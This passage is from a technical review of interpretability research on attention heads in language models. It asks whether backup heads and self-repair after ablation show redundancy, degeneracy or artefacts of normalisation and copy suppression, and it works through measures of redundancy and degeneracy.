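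Michel and colleagues also found signs of stable differences between heads. The heads that mattered most on one dataset tended to matter most on another, with a correlation above 0.5. In a smaller translation model, they repeated the pruning at different stages of training. During the first two passes through the training data, performance fell steadily as they removed more heads, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. Further training made the heads less equal, and from the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score.

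Ye reports that particular heads took the same role in different training runs, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Each of two heads in one layer, for example, was classed as individually dispensable in six of ten runs. Across all the runs, 21 of the 40 heads in that layer were classed this way, so one would expect about five in ten by chance. The role of the layer stayed stable, rather than the roles of particular heads.

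*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) provides a counterpart to the finding of Voita and colleagues. It scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B for eight functions, including retrieval, arithmetic and logical reasoning. Fewer than 7% of the heads scored above a threshold of 0.001. Retrieval heads were mostly in the middle layers, while arithmetic heads were more common in later ones.

Theory also suggests that specialisation and easy pruning can go together. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer with H heads that must detect F hidden features. About H − F heads can be removed without serious loss, which leaves roughly one head per feature. With 16 heads and four features, 12 heads would be removable and the other four would be specialists. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) likewise derives both specialisation and safe pruning from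 the way a layer divides its capacity among its heads. Real language models have no agreed list of features, so nobody can check this arithmetic in them. But a large number of removable heads is not enough to show that the remaining heads are not specialists.

Heads may also become less dispensable as models grow. In the Pythia models, the rest of the network restored a much smaller share of a loss at 12 billion parameters than at 410 million. Gupta and colleagues also removed half of the heads in each model. When the removed half included as many as possible of the ten heads most important for retrieving the name, the network restored less in larger models, though it always restored something. When the heads were chosen at random, there was no steady trend with model size. An argument that relies on functions surviving damage is therefore weaker for larger models, at least on IOI sentences.

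The most general objection is that being able to do a task is different from doing it. Suppose one surgeon at a hospital performs all the heart operations and another could perform them if necessary. If the first surgeon leaves, the operations continue, but that doesn't show that the first surgeon never performed them. Likewise, the survival of name copying shows that other parts of the model can support it, but not which part supported it before. Rushing and Nanda raise the same difficulty for ablation in general. If a head contributes a lot directly but removing it doesn't hurt performance, the head could be irrelevant, or it could be important while other components compensate for its loss.

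### Iterative inference

A defender of the view can answer that the difference between doing a task and being able to do it is smaller than it seems. Under Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis, which head does a task may depend largely on which one acts first.

The hypothesis treats the residual stream as a running prediction of the next token, which each layer adjusts to reduce its error. Suppose a name needs copying, and an early component writes a signal for this into the stream. Several later heads can copy names, and the earliest one to read the signal does so. It probably also writes a second signal that the task is complete, so the other capable heads contribute little. If a researcher ablates that head, the original signal remains in the stream but the second is never written, so the next capable head copies the name. No component needs to detect the damage or have a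 dedicated repair mechanism.

On this account, a primary head and its backup might be the same kind of component in different places. The primary head would then do the task because of its position, which would not make it a specialist.

Some general evidence supports the idea of a running guess. Many components contribute to the final logits, and models can remain fairly accurate even without their last layer. Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads that respond to signs that their own task is complete. They added a head's output to the residual stream just before that same head and ran the model again, so that the head received its own output as part of its input.

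Some heads had a smaller direct effect when their own output was added back to the stream they read. Rushing and Nanda call these heads self-repressing. They added one, three and five times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, and its direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. This would be expected if the output includes a signal that the task no longer needs doing. However, the direct effect of other heads, called self-reinforcing, grew, and some heads showed both responses. Self-repression could also have a simpler cause in some cases. A layer normalises the stream before its heads read it, so adding a large vector makes everything else in the stream relatively smaller. Adding unrelated vectors of the same size would help to distinguish the two explanations.

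In another experiment, Rushing and Nanda replaced the residual stream that the backup name movers read with the one that the name movers read. The backups began to copy names. They evidently respond to the same input as the name movers, and something between the two points normally suppresses their copying.

A signal that the copying is complete could be what restrains the backups, but the experiment can't establish this. Rushing and Nanda note that moving the stream in this way is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP in between. It removes the name movers' output along with everything else those layers write, so any of it could have restrained the backups.

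The rule that the earliest capable head does the task also fits the IOI circuit only loosely. Rushing and Nanda say the name movers are in earlier layers than the backups, but of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed, only 11.2 and 11.9 come after all three name movers. Head 9.0 closely resembled a name mover even before the knockout, yet it normally helped only slightly. It is in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so it cannot receive a signal from them, and its position cannot explain why it helped so little. It must therefore differ from them in how it responds to the input or in what it writes. Either difference is a reason to call 9.6 and 9.9 specialists.

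Rushing and Nanda themselves say there is a wealth of evidence against the hypothesis. Their impression is that models do not repair previous-token and induction heads, although later experiments found some signs of compensation for induction heads. They also point to the S-inhibition heads, which form one stage of a multi-stage circuit. A later head cannot easily take over such a stage, because it also has to pass its result to the right heads further on. Some tasks may also be too complex for several heads to attempt in turn. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

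The iterative inference hypothesis is therefore most plausible for heads near the end of the model that write directly to the answer. Name movers, the best-known example of backup behaviour, are heads of this kind. Iterative inference might have seemed a less natural explanation if researchers had first found compensation in heads in the middle of a circuit.

### Do heads change roles between prompts?

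Another argument is that heads are the wrong units to study. Model designers divide attention into heads, but the functions a model learns need not follow those divisions. If a head did different jobs in different sentences, a label such as "name mover" would describe the sentences researchers chose as much as the head.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the IOI sentences. One version inserts "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the gift of the drink. Both names now occur twice, so crossing out every repeated name leaves no answer. Another version adds a third mention of Mary. GPT-2 small still gave "Mary" the higher logit in both, by 2.12 and 1.23, compared with 3.48 for the ordinary sentences.

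The researchers then searched for the responsible heads again with Wang and colleagues' path patching method and found the same 26. The two new circuits differed from the original only in having more connections, 120 and 130 instead of 110. The added connections ran from the extra mentions of Mary to the previous-token and duplicate token heads. For these sentences at least, the model solved a changed problem with the same heads in the same roles.

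Nainani and colleagues traced one apparent counterexample to the method of isolating a circuit, which ablates every connection outside it. When they isolated the original 26-head circuit and gave it sentences with three mentions of Mary, its logit difference was 3.17, far above the full model's 1.23. The ablated connections included those from the extra mentions of Mary, so the duplicate token heads could detect only "John" as a repeated name, and the circuit was unlikely to suppress "Mary" by mistake. The intact model does not have this advantage, so its heads had not taken on a new role.

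In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" on the sentences with two mentions of each name. The name movers' attention changed as well. But 8.6 was still attending to repeated names, and there were now two of them. A head can respond differently to a different input while carrying out the same operation.

However, these altered sentences are close to the originals, and a head may do other things in code or ordinary prose. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite evidence that they also handle acronyms, copying and comparisons between numbers. This is pluripotentiality, where one structure has several functions. It counts against labelling a head with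 a single job, but not against the head specialising in a few jobs.

### Functions spread across several heads

A single function can also be spread over more than one head, which He and colleagues call attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features. To look for it, they trained a substitute for each attention layer to reproduce that layer's output, using many small heads that each write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these small heads replaced the 12 original heads of a layer, with 64 active at each token.

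About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to something spread over several original heads. One of them predicts "you" when the same phrase has occurred earlier in the text. Two induction heads in layer 5 did almost equal shares of its work. Removing either would presumably leave part of the function in place without any response from the other. A function can therefore survive the loss of a head because that head performed only part of it.

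Defenders of heads as specialists can cite the same result, since most of the small heads were not spread in this way. The method also recovered narrower versions of induction heads, name movers and successor heads, so the earlier labels described something real. The figure of a quarter depends on the design, though, because He and colleagues assumed that each unit writes in one direction and made groups of units share the weights that determine where they attend.

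*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about labeling heads. All the heads in the second layer of the transformer it studies seemed to do the same thing on average, putting about 80% of their attention on the correct token. On individual sequences, though, their attention often differed, and their effects were not simply additive. The paper describes its evidence for superposition as preliminary, but heads that look identical on average may each be doing a different part of the work.

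The most detailed evidence comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. No piece of the query or key weights was confined to one head. This is weak evidence on its own, because the method allows every piece to extend over all the heads in a layer, so they also examined what some of the pieces do.

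In layer 1, one head looks like a typical previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that together direct attention to recent tokens. Both had their largest weights in that head but also substantial weights in others. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly. The supposed previous-token head was therefore the clearest example of a behavior shared by most of the layer. That behavior was also not the head's only function, since only about 60% of its attention went to the previous token. The same query piece, combined with a different key piece, directed attention to punctuation and line breaks.

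This is strong evidence that a function can be spread across several heads, but it does not show that the heads are interchangeable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared which parts of the residual stream the heads read from and write to, and found that the overlap was mostly close to what random weights would give. They cautiously suggest that several heads attend to the previous token because together they can carry more information from it than one head could. If so, losing one head would lose information that the others do not carry, and the model would have little true redundancy here.

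Splitting the weights more finely does not always eliminate the known roles either. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies another such method to GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. In head 3.0, a duplicate token head, it found pieces that respond mainly to "John". Ablating them greatly weakened the head's attention from the second "John" to the first. Head 8.6 still looked like an S-inhibition head and 9.6 like a name mover. This shows that a description in terms of heads can agree with a finer one, but the analysis began with heads whose roles were already known, so it was not an independent search for the best units.

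The argument about units is also narrower than the view it supports. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found were often highly specialised. For example, one key piece responds to the word "it", and a value piece responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". If these pieces are better units than heads, the model has more specialists than we would count by looking at heads, and they are in different places.

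## The view that backups show specialists with overlapping abilities

Backup heads may instead suggest that a model does have specialists. If two heads have different abilities that partly overlap, each can compensate for the loss of the other on the tasks both can do, and both are still specialists. On this view, self-repair is a case of degeneracy, which requires the parts to be different from each other. Self-repair would then be evidence against the idea that only one head can do each task, but not against the idea that heads specialize in particular tasks.

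No published study seems to have applied the concept of degeneracy to backup heads. Interpretability researchers usually speak of redundancy. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), for example, calls the redundancy among heads functional rather than wasteful, because it lets a model keep working when some parts fail. Anyone arguing for degeneracy therefore has to draw the theory from biology and the evidence from experiments done for other purposes.

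### Why specialists would overlap

Edelman and Gally argued in 2001 that designed and evolved systems achieve robustness differently, and Whitacre builds on their argument. Engineers usually give each component one job, eliminate side effects, and add spare copies of anything that might fail. Nobody assigns jobs in an evolved system, so its components acquire several functions, some of which overlap. Yeast cells, for instance, have a family of adhesion proteins that normally play different roles in development but can take over one another's roles when the cell changes how much of them it makes.

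Engineers give all the heads in a transformer layer the same design, but training determines what each one does. One would therefore expect some of the kind of overlap found in evolved systems, although heads with the same design could also end up as near-copies.

Whitacre illustrates the difference with a model of agents that can each do two kinds of task, but only one at a time. When demand for one task rises, an agent can leave its other task to help, and a third agent can fill the gap. Help can travel a long way through a chain of these moves. But if all the agents in a group have the same two abilities, spare agents can't help anyone outside the group.

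If backup heads are like the overlapping agents, a head that takes over name copying may do less of something else, because attending more to "Mary" means attending less to other words. Most experiments on the IOI task measure only how well the model chooses between two names, so they would miss any decline in the head's other functions.

Three findings fit the idea of overlapping specialists quite well. First, repair is usually incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda found that it varies greatly from one token to the next. An identical spare should restore about the same share of the lost effect each time, whereas a head with somewhat different abilities should be a good substitute on some texts and a poor one on others. This is only suggestive, because a mixture of unrelated mechanisms would also make repair vary.

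Heads that seem dispensable on one task can matter on another. For example, the heads that GPT-2 XL did not need for predicting Wikipedia text were important for reciting its training data. If these heads had been exact copies of the remaining ones, they would have been dispensable for both tasks.

Finally, GPT-2 small has few backups. Its last three layers contain 33 heads besides the name movers, and Wang and colleagues classed only eight of them as backups. Although the exact number is arbitrary, all eight had some tendency to copy names, or at least to track them, before the knockout. If any head could do any job, as in Lashley's theory of equipotentiality, one would expect many more heads to respond.

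### Lesions and active inference

Neuroscientists have used degeneracy to explain why two lesions can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. If either of two structures can support a function, the function is seriously impaired only when both are lost. Sajid and colleagues call this a superadditive effect. Two of them, Cathy Price and Karl Friston, wrote about degeneracy and the anatomy of cognition in 2002.

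Groups of attention heads often show the same pattern, but overlapping abilities are not the only possible cause. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned about the world. Certain heads push the model towards the answer that fits this prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 of these heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of the heads alone would not have changed the answer.

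Removing any one of the 21 heads still reduced the expected answer's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits. Each head added a little to that lead, and the answer changed only when the lead fell far enough. Heads that add up in this way can look as if they cover for one another without sharing any function or responding to one another's loss. The pattern was also much weaker in another model, PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for about 60% of the group's effect.

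Sajid and colleagues go further and redefine degeneracy in terms of beliefs. They work within active inference, a theory in which the brain maintains a model of what causes its sensations and updates its beliefs about those causes. Degeneracy is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the beliefs after an observation. Redundancy is the distance those beliefs have moved from the earlier ones. The two are related by

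redundancy = cost − degeneracy

where cost measures how improbable the inferred causes were under the earlier beliefs.

Suppose you think a person is equally likely to lift a cup with either hand. You then learn that the cup is in the air, but not which hand is holding it. Your beliefs are still 50:50, so degeneracy is 1 bit. They haven't changed, so redundancy is zero, and the cost is 1 bit. If you then see that it was the right hand, you are no longer uncertain, so degeneracy falls to zero. Redundancy rises to 1 bit, and the cost stays the same.

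This definition is hard to apply to attention heads. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, not for the possible causes of an observation, so a researcher would first have to decide what the model's beliefs are about. Sajid and colleagues also hold that neither quantity belongs to a particular neuronal system, because both depend on the whole structure of beliefs. Their theory may describe a whole model's flexibility, but we can't use it to determine whether head 10.10 is a copy of head 9.9.

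### Degeneracy across trained networks

Machine learning researchers already use "degeneracy" in a different sense, where "solution degeneracy" means that different networks solve the same task in different ways. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which researchers measured this by training many recurrent networks on the same task. One measure was how much the networks' behaviour differed on inputs unlike those in training.

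The best-known biological example is the crustacean gut circuit that Bernard uses to illustrate degeneracy. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of it, varying the properties of the neurons and the strengths of seven synapses. About 2% met all 15 criteria for a realistic rhythm, and their synaptic strengths ranged over two orders of magnitude.

Solution degeneracy does not imply that any single network has backups. Two training runs might each produce only one name mover, in different places, and each model would fail if it lost that head. Or every run might produce the same three name movers and the same eight backups, so that each model had plenty of overlap even though the models did not differ. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares the heads of models trained repeatedly from the same design, so it is mostly about a different question from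 self-repair.

Variation between models makes averages harder to interpret. Bernard warns that averaging over animals with different internal arrangements can produce a description that fits none of them. The same could happen if researchers averaged the effect of removing "head 9.9" over several training runs, because the head might have a different job in each.

### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

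In 1999, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to measure both properties within a single system. It relies on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With H for entropy, the mutual information between a set of components X and an output O is

I(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the components affect the output or the output affects the components. Tononi and colleagues therefore injected random noise into the chosen components and measured how much information about that noise reached the output. All values of I below come from such perturbations.

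Redundancy is the sum of what the components convey individually, minus what they convey together:

R = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; O) − I(X; O)

If three components each convey a different bit, their individual values sum to three bits and together they convey three, so R is 0. If they all convey the same bit, the individual values still sum to three but together they convey only one, so R is 2.

Degeneracy takes subsets of every size into account. For a system of n components, Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give the formula as

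D = Σₖ [⟨I(Xᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) I(X; O)]

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n, Xᵏ is a subset of k components, and the angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of that size. The second term is what a subset would convey if information grew in proportion to size. D is therefore large when small subsets already convey most of what the whole system does.

In a system of two components, D is always half of R, so the two measures can rank systems differently only when there are at least three components. In the examples below, each component conveys two one-bit facts about the output, and the systems differ only in how the components share those facts.

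| How the facts are shared | One component | Two components | All three | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fact is shared | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One fact common to all, one private to each | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Three facts, each held by two components | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Exact copies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The middle columns give the average information in bits. In the third row, a single component conveys 2 bits, 1 more than its proportional share, and a pair conveys 3 bits, also 1 more than its share. The whole system always conveys exactly its share, so D is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

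The last row is a problem for the usual interpretation. For exact copies, D is half of R however many copies there are. Paclet and Duprat say that a fully redundant system is not degenerate because the terms in an equivalent form of the formula cancel, but those terms don't cancel for exact copies. The copies in the table therefore score as high as the components that share their facts in pairs, and higher than the components in the second row, even though each of those has one common function and one of its own, which is close to the textbook idea of degeneracy.

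Partial overlap can give a higher D than copying once there are four components. Suppose the components hold facts 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. Then D is about 3.3 and R is 4. If all four components instead hold the same two facts, D is 3 and R is 6. A high D therefore doesn't establish degeneracy by itself, and one would have to compare it with R and with the information at each subset size.

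Tononi and colleagues also found that degeneracy rose with complexity in simulated networks. Whitacre explains that complexity was low when neurons fired independently or all fired together, and high in networks whose parts were both specialised and integrated. This seems to support the link between degeneracy and specialists. *Entropy, mutual information, and systematic measures of structured spiking neural networks* (2019) proves that a highly degenerate network must be complex. However, complexity in that proof means that the components depend on one another, which copies also do, so the proof does not show that a degenerate network has specialists.

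### Applying the measures to attention heads

Nobody appears to have calculated Tononi and colleagues' measure of degeneracy for the heads of a language model. One obstacle is the number of subsets of heads, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) point out in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* that even 100 components are too many. They propose counting the connections that a network could lose without cutting any route between its parts. That works for gene networks, but in a transformer every head can already send information to every later layer through the residual stream, so the wiring reveals little about what a head does.

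A researcher could test every subset of a smaller group of heads, since the three name movers and eight backups form only 2,047 non-empty subsets. Estimating the information would be harder. Kocaoglu and Alexander used networks of ten components that were each either on or off. When they tried 100 components, their estimates stopped rising once they perturbed more than about 20, because the simulations were too short to sample the possible states. They calculate that an accurate estimate might need 10³⁰ time steps. A head in GPT-2 small has far more possible states than an on-off component, because its output is a vector of 64 numbers before the output matrix.

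Researchers could simplify the problem by treating each head as either intact or ablated. They would also have to choose which output to measure. The choice between "Mary" and "John" contains at most one bit, while the full set of logits contains much more, so heads that seem to have the same effect on the choice may affect the logits differently.

Even then, the measure would give a strange result for backups. A model might have two heads, either of which is enough for the right answer, and we could switch each off at random half the time. If we do this only to the first head, the answer never changes, because the second is enough on its own. The first head therefore conveys no information about the output, and the same is true of the second. If we do it to both, the model loses both heads a quarter of the time and gets the answer wrong, so together they convey 0.81 bits. R is then 0 + 0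 − 0.81 = −0.81, and D is half of that, about −0.41.

A perfect backup therefore has negative degeneracy. The formula for R subtracts synergy, which is information available only from several components together, and damage that shows up only when both heads fail is a form of synergy. Kocaoglu and Alexander saw negative values in some of their simulations and thought their biological meaning was unclear. In this example, a negative value means that the system masks small amounts of damage but not large ones.

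Holding the second head at its normal output wouldn't solve the problem. A backup contributes little while the primary heads are working, as *Mechanistic Tomography* also notes, so an experimenter who kept the backup from responding would miss its ability to help. The measure suits parts that are all active at once, but biologists also count a system as degenerate if one part stays latent until another fails.

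The closest work on language models ranks heads by the balance between synergy and redundancy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than ablating heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also did more damage than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. This suggests that measures of shared information can predict which heads a model can lose with little effect. But the ranking doesn't show which head could replace which, or whether two redundant heads would behave differently on another task.

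*Shannon invariants* (2025) offers a possible way around the problem of size. It calculates the average degree to which information is available from several components, without working out every combination. This average could show how much overlap a large model has, but we still have to look at what the heads do to find out whether a given backup is a copy or a different specialist.

### Are backup heads copies or different specialists?

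Whether backup heads are redundant or degenerate depends partly on whether a difference in weights counts as a difference in structure. Paclet and Duprat discuss a published example of a neuron that receives four inputs. If each input is strong enough to make the neuron fire on its own, the inputs are redundant. If the inputs are weaker and differ in strength, so that only some combinations make the neuron fire, those combinations are degenerate. Only the strengths of the synapses differ between the two cases, so the example implies that they are part of the structure.

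If weights count as structure, any two heads are structurally different, so no pair could be redundant. Paclet and Duprat raise the same difficulty for biology, where no two groups of neurons are identical. They recommend ignoring structure and comparing effects on the output. Kocaoglu and Alexander call a component structurally different if it performs a different function under normal conditions, a definition that is easier to apply to heads.

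By that standard, four of the eight backups in GPT-2 small (9.7, 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9) are good evidence for degeneracy, because they normally do something different from the name movers but contribute to the right answer after the knockout. The other four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, so redundancy is more plausible for them.

All the name movers and backups are in the last three of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, where there is some independent reason to expect near-copies. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* also compared heads within each layer and found that those in the middle layers were more distinctive than those in the early and late layers.

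Heads can also look alike because of how researchers select them. In models without a documented circuit, Gong and colleagues identified induction heads by whether the heads attended to the right position in repeated random text. Heads that pass this test are similar in that respect but may differ in others.

Behaviour on one kind of sentence can't distinguish copies from degenerate parts, because degenerate parts may also behave identically there. Paclet and Duprat argue that copies continue to agree when conditions change, while degenerate parts diverge. They cite an experiment on the gastric mill, another rhythmic circuit in the crab's gut. Experimenters can start its rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide, and the two methods recruit different neurons but produce similar rhythms. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently, but a signal from a sensory neuron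 affected them in much the same way. An experimenter who had tried only that signal might have concluded that the two mechanisms were the same.

Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy depends on which output one measures and how one disturbs the system, as well as on the system itself. The negative heads illustrate how much the choice of output matters for attention heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes how negative heads and backup heads respond to the name movers in the IOI task. While the name movers are promoting "Mary", the negative heads attend to that name more and lower its score, and the backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it, and the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair.

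If the function is to keep "Mary" ahead of "John", this is a strong example of degeneracy, because two kinds of head help preserve that result by opposite means. But the negative heads don't copy the right name, so if that is the function, only the backups have abilities that overlap with those of the name movers. The negative heads are then specialists with a different job whose response happens to help.

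*Multistability and metastability* (Kelso, 2012) uses "synergy" differently from information theory, to mean a group of parts that temporarily act as a single unit. The jaw, tongue and teeth form one such group for speaking and another for chewing. The mark of a synergy is that when something disturbs one part, the others immediately compensate and the function survives. Self-repair is also immediate, since it happens within one pass through the model. Perhaps the name movers, backups and negative heads are one unit, and the specialist is the group rather than any single head.

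The comparison is imperfect because in a transformer only later parts can compensate for earlier ones. A synergy can also consist of specialists, such as the jaw and tongue, which can do different things. So Kelso's account is compatible with overlapping specialists, though it makes the group at least as important as its members.

Researchers could test this more directly in existing models by comparing the four backups that resemble name movers with the real name movers on lists, dialogue, code and text in other languages, before and after a knockout. If both groups kept attending to the same words and copying them on all these texts, the heads would be redundant for practical purposes. Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads copying names in general text but did not make this comparison. Nainani and colleagues found that heads kept their roles in slightly altered IOI sentences, but a primary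 head and its backup might still behave differently under larger changes.

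## The view that compensation is a by-product of the intervention

When Rushing and Nanda first saw self-repair, they assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. They became more doubtful after finding that part of the effect comes from the arithmetic of the model's last step and occurs without any component changing what it does. Training never exposes a model to ablations, and an ablation can create a combination of internal values that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting consequences of putting a model in such a state.

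An output can survive the loss of a head in several ways without anything else taking over the head's job. People who treat self-repair as evidence for or against specialists usually assume that something else did take over.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Most transformers normalise the residual stream with LayerNorm or a close relative. For a stream x, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b

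where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the stream's entries, g and b are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The division by σ is what matters here. Because σ depends on the whole stream, removing one head changes how much every other component contributes to the logits.

Rushing and Nanda work this out for a head in the last layer of a model whose MLPs run in parallel with the heads, so that no head or MLP can respond to the ablation. With S for the divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor afterwards, the correct token's logit changes by

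Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term comes from rescaling everything that was already there, and the second is the lost direct effect, slightly rescaled. If the divisor shrinks, the first term is positive for any token with a positive logit and offsets part of the loss.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, measured from the average logit, and the head's direct effect is 0.5. The ablation shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the formula for self-repair gives 0.19, nearly two fifths of the direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

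The divisor tends to shrink because components often write in similar directions. Removing an output that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore its size. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. Only the divisor could change in response to the ablation, so the improvement cannot have come from a backup.

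To estimate normalisation's contribution more generally, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. Normalisation's share averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect, across many layers of several models. They rightly call this figure directional rather than precise. On some tokens the ratio was enormous, so they counted anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation restores about 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores more than the whole effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others.

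The 30% is also a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair. If all the mechanisms together restored 60% of a head's direct effect, normalisation's 30% would be half of the repair.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct measurement. It calculates each head's contribution to the correct token in GPT-2 small, once with the divisor fixed and once by subtracting the head's output and recalculating the divisor. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the recalculated effect. Nothing else in the model changes in this calculation, so the whole difference is due to normalisation. But the average ignores the direction of each difference, so it doesn't show how often recalculating the divisor reduced the effect of removing a head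 and how often it increased it.

Baroni and colleagues also removed LayerNorm's varying divisor, σ, from GPT-2 models by replacing it with a fixed number in one place at a time and training the model briefly after each replacement. These models predicted text almost as well as the originals, and the difference between the two calculations fell to zero. Any self-repair in them must come from heads and MLPs, so they would be good for measuring how much self-repair remains without rescaling.

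Rescaling probably matters less in the IOI task, where researchers measure the difference between two logits. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, so a 2% rescaling adds only about 0.07. Gupta and colleagues measured rescaling's contribution in GPT-2 XL as they removed more of the heads that retrieve the name. It never exceeded 0.21 logits and became slightly harmful once they removed about 140 heads.

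### Anti-erasure

In the hydra study, late MLPs pushed the leading answer down less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. The head's direct effect is x, so one would expect its removal to cost x. But without the head's output the neuron has nothing to respond to, so it subtracts nothing. The logit falls by only 0.3x, and

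self-repair = −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x

No other component has done the head's job. The head's contribution has disappeared along with the correction to it.

This only works if the neuron responds to the head. If some earlier component drove both, the neuron would still subtract 0.7x after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full x.

Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons by ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They selected the tokens on which that layer repaired the most and, for each token, identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit, so anyone who looked only at whole layers would have missed the erasure.

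A few neurons can produce much of a layer's self-repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on over 40% of the tokens tested, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also observed, without giving a statistic, that a few top neurons together often produced nearly all of the layer's repair.

However, they suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed, by amounts that matter in total but largely cancel out. When thousands of neurons move up and down, the few that move furthest in the helpful direction will always look important, and their shares can add up to more than 100%. The top neurons also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. In Llama-7B, only the most helpful neuron normally had a negative effect, so anti-erasure may not explain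 what the other top neurons did.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also suppress predictions made by earlier components. The best-understood example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* illustrates its behaviour with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again, because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

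The head's weights fit this description. The researchers gave the head a query representing the prediction of one token and compared it with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token itself. They also calculated how the head changes the logits when it attends to a given token. For 85% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

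They then tested how well copy suppression explains the head's behaviour on ordinary web text. They deleted all of the head's output except its suppression of earlier words that the model was already predicting strongly. The remaining output preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

In the IOI task, losing the name movers leaves the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with less to suppress, which is how they come to account for 39% of the self-repair. To find each later head's share, the researchers compared its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) with its contribution afterwards (y):

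share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

If the negative heads together contributed −2 before the ablation and −1.2 afterwards, they would gain 0.8. If all the other later heads gained 1.2 between them, the negative heads' share of the total gain would be 0.8 / 2, or 40%, close to the real figure of 39%. The share is large because these heads subtract a lot in the intact model, so they can gain a lot by subtracting less. The 39% is a share of the later heads' net response, not of what the name movers had contributed.

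The same mechanism makes the negative heads look like backups for each other. When head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, the token is predicted less strongly, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. If a researcher removes head 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses the token more. Head 11.10 follows the same rule in both cases, even though it seems to take over from head 10.7.

### Ablation as a dose

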